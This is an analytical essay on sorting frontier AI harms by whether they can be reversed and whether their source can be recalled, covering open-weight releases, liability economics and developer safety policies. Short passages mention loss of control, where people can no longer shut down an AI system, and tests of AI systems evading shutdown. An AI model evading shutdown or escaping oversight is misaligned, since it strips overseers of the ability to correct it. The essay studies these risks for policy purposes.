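# Classifying frontier AI harms by whether they can be reversed or recalled

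## What it means to reverse a harm and to recall its source

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Like other products, they can hurt people. The law usually responds after an injury, when a court awards damages, a manufacturer recalls a faulty part or a judge orders a company to stop. Some lawyers and AI researchers doubt that this will work for every harm a frontier model might cause, because some harms are permanent and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. One proposal is therefore to sort AI harms by whether they can be corrected, and to consider setting rules in advance, especially for those that cannot.

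### Rules before the harm, correction after it

An ex ante rule is a legal requirement that applies before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or a ban. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, gives the example of new prescription drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before they go on sale in the United States. Ex post correction is any response after harm occurs. For example, a carmaker that discovers weak brakes in cars already on the road recalls and repairs them, and drivers who have crashed can sue for damages.

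In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sorted proposals for AI by whether they act before or after a harm. Licences, tests before release and limits on what a model may do come before; incident reports and duties to take down content come after. Liability for damages does some of both, since it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. On their account, the choice depends largely on the harm, and prevention is worth more where the harm is hard or impossible to reverse, such as physical injury or election interference. Prevention also matters more when harm happens quickly, since a faked video that spreads in the last days of a campaign leaves no time for a remedy. But a regulator who acts early has to predict the harm, and a general-purpose technology has so many uses that the rule may well restrict harmless ones.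 Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what goes wrong, but people are harmed in the meantime.

### Withdrawing the source

People call both a death and the release of a model irreversible, but the word covers two different properties. Reversibility is the extent to which a harm's effects can be undone, and at what cost and delay. Recallability is the extent to which the harm's source can be withdrawn from use, whether that source is a model, a file, a piece of knowledge or a running AI system. For an AI model, recallability depends mostly on who holds the weights.

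A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. When a user types a question, software turns the words into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of arithmetic operations, and turns the result back into words. Nearly everything a model can do depends on its weights, as do most of the refusals that developers train into it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

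*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access that companies can give to their models, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download and reuse. For recall, the important distinction is between hosted and open-weight models, which meet near the middle of that scale. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, runs only on computers its provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. (Most open-weight models do not meet the stricter definition of "open source", because their developers keep back the training data and code.) In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than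 a year behind the best hosted ones, so the question of recall applies to models close to the frontier.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do when something goes wrong: watch how people use the model, limit their requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Its new holder can remove the safeguards, compress the model to run on cheaper machines, connect it to other software, and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge.

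There is little dispute that open release is one-directional. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, so critics of openness are not the only ones who hold this view.

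Still, "cannot be recalled" slightly overstates the case. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models also takes so much computing power and expertise that, according to Tse and colleagues, the danger of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A provider can recall a model it hosts only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

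Users also value open models partly because no one can recall them. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' data on site, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model overnight. Tse and colleagues list other benefits, including outside scrutiny, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. A rule that kept weights closed so that models could be recalled would sacrifice some of these benefits.

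### Undoing the effect

Environmental lawyers and economists studied reversibility long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, starts from the problem that every loss is irreversible in some sense, even the loss of an afternoon to tennis, because time runs in one direction. Whether a harm counts as reversible therefore depends on how one describes it. Suppose an employer finds that its screening software was biased and offers a rejected applicant the job eight months later. The offer ends the harm if the harm was lacking the job, but if it was going eight months without a salary, the employer can only compensate the applicant with money.

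Sunstein's solution is to treat reversibility as "a continuum, not a dichotomy" and to ask what reversal would cost. People can replant a forest if they have the money and can wait decades, but no amount of money can bring back the dead. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, distinguishes three variables: how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke them, and how far something else can substitute for what people lost. Most disagreement about compensation concerns the third variable. Damages paid to a bereaved family, for example, are a correction in the legal sense but do not reverse the death. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for this by calling a loss irreparable either when nothing can restore the earlier state or when what can be done is not enough.

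Assessors of AI systems already grade harms this way. The scale in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) ranks harms by how much effort it takes to overcome them. Time spent correcting wrong information is highly remediable; extra costs, stress and minor ailments are moderately so; lasting illness and death are the least remediable. Under the framework, assessors also consider whether some groups would find the same harm harder to overcome. This is useful because a remedy helps only the people who can obtain it. Curl and Rozenshtein make the related point that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that people who can't afford a lawyer, or whose losses are too small to justify suing, often go uncompensated.

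### Four combinations, and a third question

Since the two questions are independent, they give four combinations. Each cell below has one example.

| | The source can be withdrawn | The source cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **The effect can largely be undone** | A biased hiring tool on a vendor's servers: the vendor corrects it or switches it off, and the employer reconsiders or compensates the applicants. | An open-weight model that someone uses for spam: mail services filter and delete the messages, but the copies of the model remain. |
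| **The effect cannot be undone** | A hosted chatbot linked to a user's death: the provider can change the model for everyone within days, but the death is final. | An open-weight model that helps someone make a weapon: the deaths are final, and other people still hold the model. |

The examples fit their cells only roughly. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. If they are right, withdrawing the model cannot reverse those deaths but may prevent others, so a recall has value even when the harm is irreversible. Spam is the opposite case, since each message is a minor, temporary nuisance, but filtering has to continue for as long as copies of the model exist. Some spam is also fraudulent, and its victims may never recover their money.

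If a hosted model gave the same help as in the weapon example, its provider could close the account and repair the safeguard, but the person would still have the instructions. The source of the danger would then no longer be the model but the person's knowledge, which the provider cannot recall.

The placement of the hiring tool is the most contested. *Article 7* of the EU's AI Act sets the criteria for adding new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One criterion is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, and the Act does not allow any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights to be considered easily reversible. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law. Discrimination might still be corrected slowly or with difficulty, so the article does not prove that it belongs with the permanent harms. But the article is evidence against classifying discrimination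 as a minor harm that courts can easily correct later.

The size of a harm is a separate question from whether it can be reversed or its source recalled. Magnitude is how many people a harm affects and how badly, while permanence is how long it lasts if nobody can undo it. Losing a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example, is permanent but minor. A cyberattack that shut down payments across a country for two days would be a very large harm, but most people would recover from it. Catastrophic harm means harm above a stated size, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and each law or company sets its own threshold. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) accordingly proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic harms. The AI Act also lists the extent of a harm and its reversibility as separate criteria.

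Irreversibility is not cleanly separate from magnitude. In the 2008 paper, Sunstein concedes that, on one reading, irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm more serious. On that reading, a law that sets a high enough threshold for the size of a harm would catch most of what matters. The objection has less force against recallability. A model that nobody can withdraw may have done no harm so far, but its developer has lost the ability to respond if it does.

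### The proposed sorting

The proposal puts AI harms into two groups. Ex post correction can handle the first, which includes faulty products and discriminatory decisions. It may fail for the second, which has four candidates:

- Released model weights, which their developer cannot withdraw.
- The spread of dangerous knowledge, for instance of how to make a pathogen more contagious.
- Entrenched power, meaning power that elections, courts, markets and other ordinary means can no longer remove.
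- Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

These four things differ in kind. A release of weights is an event that may or may not lead to harm, and its importance depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already allow. Knowledge does harm only through people able to use it, and some of what they need is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey. Entrenched power is unusual because it disables the courts and elections that would otherwise correct it.

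Entrenched power and loss of control also belong among the uncorrectable harms by definition, since each term implies that there is no going back. Evidence is needed to establish whether such states occur, and whether a situation that looks like one is only temporary. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises three bands of loss of control distinguished by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: deviation, where harm stays below national consequence; bounded loss of control, where severe damage is difficult but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Only the last clearly belongs among the uncorrectable harms. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

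Sorting harms this way is a hypothesis, and some people who accept its premise reject the conclusion it seems to support. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, on the site dri.es, treats irreversibility as the strongest argument for restricting an open-weight release, but would block a release only in rare cases with extraordinary evidence. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, in AI Frontiers, argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only where a risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce it. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, takes the other side and considers liability after the fact inadequate on its own for frontier AI.

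Several kinds of evidence can help to decide between them:

- Economic theory identifies the conditions under which the threat of damages makes a company careful enough; one of them fails when the company is judgment-proof, that is, unable to pay the full damages it causes.
- AI developers have published safety policies, some of which use irreversibility to pick out the risks that need special treatment.
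- Governments and scientists have tried before now to suppress dangerous knowledge after publication, with results that historians can examine.
- Experimenters have measured uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI model, and have tested how long the safeguards on open models last.
- Companies have occasionally pulled a model back, and what became of the copies is a direct test of recallability.
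- Court files and public inquiries cover permanent harm to individuals, including deaths.
- Political scientists have studied how often power that seemed immovable was in fact removed.
- Tests of whether AI systems evade shutdown, together with real incidents and emergency plans, bear on whether people could regain control.
- The texts of frontier AI laws reveal whether legislators selected harms by size, by permanence or by both.
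- Policy proposals place advance rules at different points, from the training of a model to its release and use, and each placement rests on assumptions about what correction can still achieve at that point.

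## Theory: when correction after the fact is enough

Liability can prevent even harms that it cannot undo, because companies want to avoid paying damages. Economists have worked out when this incentive is strong enough to make advance rules unnecessary, and whether the harm is permanent matters less than one might expect.

### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that should decide whether society controls a danger through liability or regulation: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Irreversibility is not one of the four, so it matters in this theory only if it changes one of them or makes it harder for courts to set damages at the right level.

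In one case, a company sells a chatbot that prepares tax returns, and a fault makes it miscalculate deductions. In another, a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model.

Liability has an advantage when the company knows more than the government, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. The seller of the tax chatbot receives the complaints and can find the fault more easily than an inspector could. The developer of the open-weight model also knows more than a regulator about how it trained the model, but it can't see what people do with their copies. Governments hold some of the relevant knowledge, such as which steps in building a biological weapon are the hardest. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) covers this kind of case, in which only the company knows one part of the harm and only the regulator knows another.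 Companies that underestimate the part known to the regulator take too little care, and a legal standard can make them take more.

The two cases differ most in whether the company responsible can pay for the losses. If the tax chatbot costs 10,000 customers $500 each, the seller or its insurer can probably pay the $5 million total. The losses from a misused frontier model might exceed any developer's assets.

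Customers of the tax chatbot know who sold it to them, but a person harmed through an open-weight model may never find out that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. A victim who traces the model must persuade a court that its developer should be liable for a stranger's misuse, and courts seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. National borders make this harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

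Courts can offset some of these escapes from liability by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that if a company has to pay in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore its full incentive to avoid harm. This works only if the company can afford the higher damages.

Liability costs little to run until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. With thousands of software sellers and few serious accidents, lawsuits are still probably the cheaper system for faults like the tax chatbot's. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so inspecting them all would cost less, unless the rule also covered everyone who fine-tunes a copy.

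These factors favor liability for the tax chatbot and at least some advance regulation for the released model. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone is best when companies can pay in full and are always sued for the harm they cause, while regulation alone is best when they can pay very little or are seldom sued. Between these extremes, it is best to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

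### When the company cannot pay

Shavell's model also shows how limited assets weaken the incentive to take precautions. A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. But a company that has assets *y* and is sued with probability *q* after an accident minimises *x* + *p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, further increases in harm don't change how much the company spends on precautions.

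Suppose a company worth $100 billion develops a model that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $5 billion would cut the chance to 0.1%. Even if the company is certain to face suit, its own calculation differs greatly from society's:

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $2 billion | $0.1 billion |
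| Saving from the precaution | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Saving minus the $5 billion cost | $13 billion | –$4.1 billion |

The precaution is an excellent investment for society but a bad one for the company, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem. The company would have to be worth about $556 billion for damages alone to justify the precaution. The largest technology companies are worth more than that, so the problem is less severe when one of them develops the model. The calculation leaves out other motives, such as reputation, fear of prosecution and the managers' consciences.

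A tax on expected harm would avoid the problem, since the company would pay before any accident and could afford the bill. In the example, it would owe $20 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it, so it would spend the $5 billion on the precaution. But to set the tax, the government would need to know both probabilities and the size of the harm. If a safety standard required the precaution instead, the regulator would need less exact knowledge, but would still have to know that the precaution exists and roughly how well it works.

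Nuclear power is an older example of an industry that can cause more harm than it can pay for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does nothing to limit the damage a reactor can do. Judges sometimes find ways to limit "enormous" liability that they consider unfair, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, so AI developers might end up with something like a cap for harms on this scale even without a statute.

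The judgment-proof problem depends on the size of the loss, not on whether it is permanent. If the country fully recovered from the $2 trillion loss within ten years, the company's incentive would be just as weak. A wrongful-death suit over a chatbot concerns a permanent loss, but a large developer can pay the damages. Permanence does affect how accurately courts can set damages. A court can look up the price of a replacement car, but a life or a lost limb has no market price, and if courts set the figure too low, companies will take too little care.

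### The value of keeping a choice open

Permanence matters in its own right when people expect to learn more later. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both economics papers from 1974, made this argument independently. A planner can leave a valley wild this year and flood it for a dam next year, but can't do the reverse. If next year will bring better information about what the valley is worth, leaving it wild now has extra value, because whoever decides next year can act on it. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

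The release of model weights has the same structure. Suppose that publishing a model at once brings a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, and carries a 10% chance of a harm of 200. The expected harm is 20, so publishing at once is worth –10. The developer could instead host the model for a year, which brings a benefit of 2. If the model proves safe, the developer then publishes it and gains 7 more. Otherwise the developer withdraws it, which limits the harm to 5. Hosting first is worth 2 + (0.9 × 7) – (0.1 × 5) = 7.8.

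If the harm from open release were 20 instead of 200, immediate publication would be worth 10 – 2 = 8, slightly more than hosting first. The two options are worth the same at a harm of 22. So even though weights cannot be recalled, waiting is justified only if the harm is large enough to outweigh what people lose during the delay.

The example assumes that a year of hosting always reveals the danger. If it revealed the danger only half the time, hosting first would be worth –1.6, and the developer would do better never to release the model. With these numbers, hosting must reveal a dangerous model at least 59% of the time for the plan to be worth anything. This is hard to achieve because some dangers appear only once people alter their copies. The developer's staff can look for these dangers during the trial year by attacking and fine-tuning the model, but a year without incidents among ordinary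 users is weak evidence about what others could do with the weights.

A regulator could impose the same sequence by law, first requiring a trial with a limited number of users and then using the results to permit full release or order a withdrawal. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock extend the reasoning to governments. They consider the case for keeping policy options open overwhelming for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible, but they do not try to establish when or whether it will arrive. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If an open model would have helped a clinic diagnose a fatal disease, the deaths of those patients during the trial year are as irreversible as deaths from misuse. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay only where waiting is easier to reverse than going ahead.

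### Formal models of when to regulate

Several economists have built models specifically for AI and other new technologies. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) considers a government that can regulate an algorithm, such as a lender's credit-scoring system, before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. A rule set before training, such as a ban on using certain data, is rigid because nobody knows yet how the system will behave. Punishing bad results after deployment is a blunt tool. The paper treats the middle stage as the most promising because inspectors can examine the finished algorithm before it makes decisions about real applicants.

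Gillis and colleagues also distinguish when a rule applies from when someone checks compliance. A law might require a lender's scoring system to be fair at deployment but leave the check until someone complains. This is workable for a hosted system. If a company publishes a model's weights, a later check can show that the company broke the rule and support a fine, but copies of the weights remain in circulation.

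*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) gives a reason not to rely on results alone. When outcomes depend partly on chance, fines for bad outcomes can punish bad luck as well as bad decisions. If companies also dislike risk, such fines may make them too cautious, so the best policy includes some checks on the algorithm itself. But where good data on outcomes exist, restrictions in advance are less necessary.

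Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* examines how fast sectors of the economy should adopt a productive new technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, society learns about the danger over time, and a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to give it up if a disaster happens. Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The argument is weaker if people can learn about a danger only by using the technology widely, because a slow start then also slows the learning.

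*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds liability to a model of this kind. If the technology turns out to be bad, its developer pays a penalty that rises with how far it developed the technology, up to a cap. Even with this liability, the best policy is still a tax combined with a hard quota on development. The model takes the liability rule as fixed, which leaves open the harder problem of choosing liability and advance rules together.

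The broadest result comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve. They study AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments. A company can control an agent by having people review its actions, by adding technical measures that make damage easier to reverse, or by removing the agent's ability to take a dangerous kind of action. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, against irreversible harm, no amount of review or measures to make damage reversible can substitute for removing the ability.

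Nagaraj and Lee measure risk as the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes. In their example, an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of episodes, so these episodes make up about 59% of the worst 1%. The average loss in that worst 1% is therefore at least about $29,700, while the limit is $2,500. Review and repair cannot bring this down, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither affects irreversible losses.

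The theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the main question is whether the assumption is true of a given system. Often it is not. A bank can hold a transfer until an employee approves it, and in a simulation earlier in the same work, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. The simulation supports the more modest claim that reviewers cannot keep up when many actions need attention at once. About 6.6 episodes in 10,000 still end in an irreversible loss, which would be roughly 660 losses in a year with a million episodes. All the numbers are illustrative. The "catastrophic" loss here is typically an $80,000 transfer, so the result is about harms that are permanent and frequent, but not necessarily enormous.

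The theorem also doesn't show that the law must require prevention, since a company might remove a dangerous ability for fear of having to pay damages. Nagaraj and Lee make a separate argument for that conclusion in the case of cyberattacks. When an attack can spread from one firm to another, each firm bears only part of the losses caused by its own weak security, so together the firms spend too little on prevention. This is an instance of Shavell's problem that companies don't pay for the harm they cause.

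### The dispute over liability

Lawyers disagree mainly about how much liability can do to control AI risks. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, considers it the best tool for many of the most pressing ones. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is, and experts disagree widely about that. Liability doesn't require settling that disagreement first, because a company pays according to the harm its systems actually do. The company also has a continuing reason to look for better precautions, whereas a company that only has to satisfy a regulator can stop once it has met the requirements.

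Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, over the usual rule of negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects them to ask similarly whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model. Shavell's theory supports this criticism. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the dangerous activity. Research and development is one of the activities that courts find hard to judge.

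Strict liability does not help if the company cannot pay. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, after near misses. If an AI system caused a moderate harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for the risk it took while it still had the money.

In the earlier example, suppose the fault that might cause the $2 trillion catastrophe also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first. The company's assets leave $1.9 trillion of the possible loss uncovered, which at a 1% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of $19 billion. If a court added $38 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company would pay this $19 billion on average. If the precaution also made small accidents nine-tenths less likely, it would save the company $18 billion, the same as it saves society,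 and the company would buy it.

The scheme is ingenious, but it depends on small accidents coming first and people recognising them as warnings. That is plausible for a hosted model, whose provider keeps records, but less so for a released one, whose first serious misuse might be the catastrophe. A court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, a task Weil thinks regulators are likely to do badly. The court has some advantage over regulators because it has a real accident to examine.

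Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over frontier models. A model may benefit many people who pay its developer nothing, and negligence lets courts consider those benefits. A company that must pay for every harm but cannot charge for every benefit may invest too little. Weil responds to the general worry about innovation that if AI is as valuable as its supporters hope, companies will have ample reason to invest even after paying for the damage.

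Ramakrishnan's more serious objection applies to liability of any kind. Developers are best placed to discover what their models can do, and society relies on them to look. But a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage companies from researching new risks and disclosing what they find, so that liability is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate.

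Lead paint litigation illustrates how liability can give companies a reason to stay ignorant of the harm they cause. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) recounts that in 2019 a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint, which the United States had banned in 1978. The case depended on the accusation that paint makers had known of the danger long before the ban. A manufacturer that had carefully avoided finding out would have been harder to sue on that ground. The case also shows that damages can come decades after a product is banned. Strict liability would remove part of the incentive to stay ignorant, because plaintiffs would no longer have to prove fault. But an AI company's own tests could still help them prove that its model caused the injury.

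Supporters of liability can fairly reply that regulators may know too little to write good rules. Weil argues that approval systems work only if officials can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Technical thresholds, such as the computing power used in training, may soon be out of date, which is partly why the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it easier to influence one agency than courts in fifty states. Yet they would choose regulation if they had to choose one, mainly because lawsuits are slow, causes are hard to prove, and the largest harms exceed what companies can pay. They want liability as well, to fill the gap until regulation exists and to encourage companies to do more than the rules require.

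Advance rules may even be good for business. Courts can make mistakes, so a careful company may still have to pay damages, and that risk may lead it to abandon a useful project. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, therefore suggest that a company that meets a safety standard should in some cases face smaller penalties, or none. This would encourage activity that largely benefits others, which is also Ramakrishnan's concern, but it would weaken the incentive to go beyond the standard.

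An insurer can pay for harm when a judgment-proof company can't, but cover makes the company less careful if the insurer can't observe how much care it takes. If the insurer can observe this, it will charge a careless company more, and in Shavell's model the company then takes the right amount of care. Schwarcz and Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, see reduced care as a real danger for AI. They draw on cybersecurity, where insurers have struggled to work out which precautions reduce losses and to get customers to adopt them.

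Tran finds private insurance most workable for AI harms where the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to measure, such as financial losses from a chatbot's false statements. For disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident, governments often have to back the insurers. No private insurer is likely to offer the company in the example $2 trillion of cover.

Insurers may also leave the market. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how a January 2026 exclusion of generative AI from insurance cover affects the penalties that courts can enforce. If the loss of cover is deep and lasts long enough, penalties settle at a lower level and stay there even after the cover returns. In one simulation, the exclusion lasts 20 periods, after which companies' ability to pay recovers fully but the legal doctrine does not. A milder loss of cover does no lasting damage in the model, however long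 it continues.

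## Company documents: how AI developers use irreversibility to select risks

A developer that could not pay the full damages for a disaster may still take precautions voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety policies, in which they commit to testing their models for certain dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when they find them. No company can do this for every conceivable harm, so each has to choose which harms to cover. OpenAI and Meta choose partly by whether anyone could remedy the harm, though their wording also covers harms that are fairly easy to repair.

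### The criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to track an ability closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track how close a model comes to enabling the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
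- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate."

Three kinds of ability met OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

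Two months before OpenAI, Meta (2025) listed four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's policy, so the agreement between the two companies is not independent support for the criteria. Meta's 2026 successor policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps all four and adds loss of control to the company's existing weapons and cyber risks. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, so irreversibility appears in two of the four criteria. None of the criteria specifies a number of deaths or dollars.

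In 2026 Meta changed what counts as a new danger by excluding general-purpose AI from its basis for comparison. Its 2025 comparison was with "existing tools and resources", which, read literally, included AI models already in circulation. Once an open-weight model had given people a dangerous ability, Meta could have dropped that danger from its list as no longer new. The danger might never have qualified again, because nobody can withdraw such a model. The 2026 wording avoids this problem, as does OpenAI's comparison with a world without frontier AI.

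These criteria all apply to the outcome, not to the model that brings it about. A weapon that a model could help someone make qualifies whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Recallability matters only later, when the companies test a particular model. At OpenAI, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and testers may fine-tune the model before testing it, as an attacker could. Meta likewise assumes that attackers will retrain an open-weight model, whereas they can only try to trick most hosted models with clever requests.

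### What the word "or" does

Because of the "or", a harm fails this criterion only if it is both gradual and remediable. The table gives an example of each combination. These examples may not meet the other criteria.

| | People could remedy it | Nobody could remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt at once** | Qualifies: a cyberattack stops card payments for two days. | Qualifies: a nerve agent kills people in a railway station. |
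| **Felt gradually** | Does not qualify: fake reviews slowly make online shops unreliable, until the shops start checking who bought what. | Qualifies: a contagious virus spreads, and there is no vaccine or treatment. |

The virus example also shows that "irremediable" has a slightly unusual meaning here. When someone releases a virus, most of the people it will kill are not yet infected, and a remedy is whatever would save them. The companies' word "inevitable" fits this reading. The criterion therefore picks out harm that nobody can stop in time, either because it happens too fast or because no one knows how. That is a good reason to act beforehand, but the harm need not be permanent, since the payment failure qualifies even though most people would soon recover from it.

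In 2026 Meta added a sentence acknowledging that its criteria can leave out some catastrophes, such as those that develop slowly or are "partially remediable". Meta leaves these to its other safety processes. But under its own criterion, a gradual harm should still qualify if nobody can remedy it. Meta may have been thinking of harms that are both gradual and partly remediable, which would be consistent with the criterion. Read literally, though, the sentence would let Meta exclude slow, permanent harms, of which entrenched power is the main example.

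### Four cases

A biological weapon fits the criteria best. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help an expert create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. The company estimates that such an agent could kill millions, and it sees few defences available to society. It is less certain that the danger is new, because that depends on how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI therefore sets its High level at a model that gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

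Irreversibility alone does not put a harm among those OpenAI tracks most closely. A nuclear explosion is sudden and cannot be undone, yet the company places nuclear weapons among its "research categories", which it studies but tracks less closely. Its reasons are that it cannot fully study the danger outside classified settings, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and that fissile material is hard to get.

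Large cyberattacks qualify mainly because they are sudden. Companies can restore many systems from backups, but they cannot recover stolen secrets or reverse deaths caused by a hospital losing power. Meta's list of cyber outcomes also includes fraud on a huge scale, in which AI runs scams that win each victim's trust over time. These losses build up victim by victim, and banks sometimes recover the money, so it is hard to call the harm instantaneous or wholly irremediable. Meta therefore seems to have included this fraud because of its scale.

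OpenAI had mass persuasion on its list of risks until 2025. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion did not fit its criteria and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI must still do its own part even if a wider response is needed.

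OpenAI's explanation for excluding persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm, which is based on deaths, injuries and financial losses. A campaign that swung a national election might cause no measurable harm of these kinds. Its effects would be only partly reversible, because voters can learn that a story was false but the winner usually stays in office until the next election. OpenAI therefore probably excluded persuasion because the harm was too small under its definition, rather than because it could be remedied.

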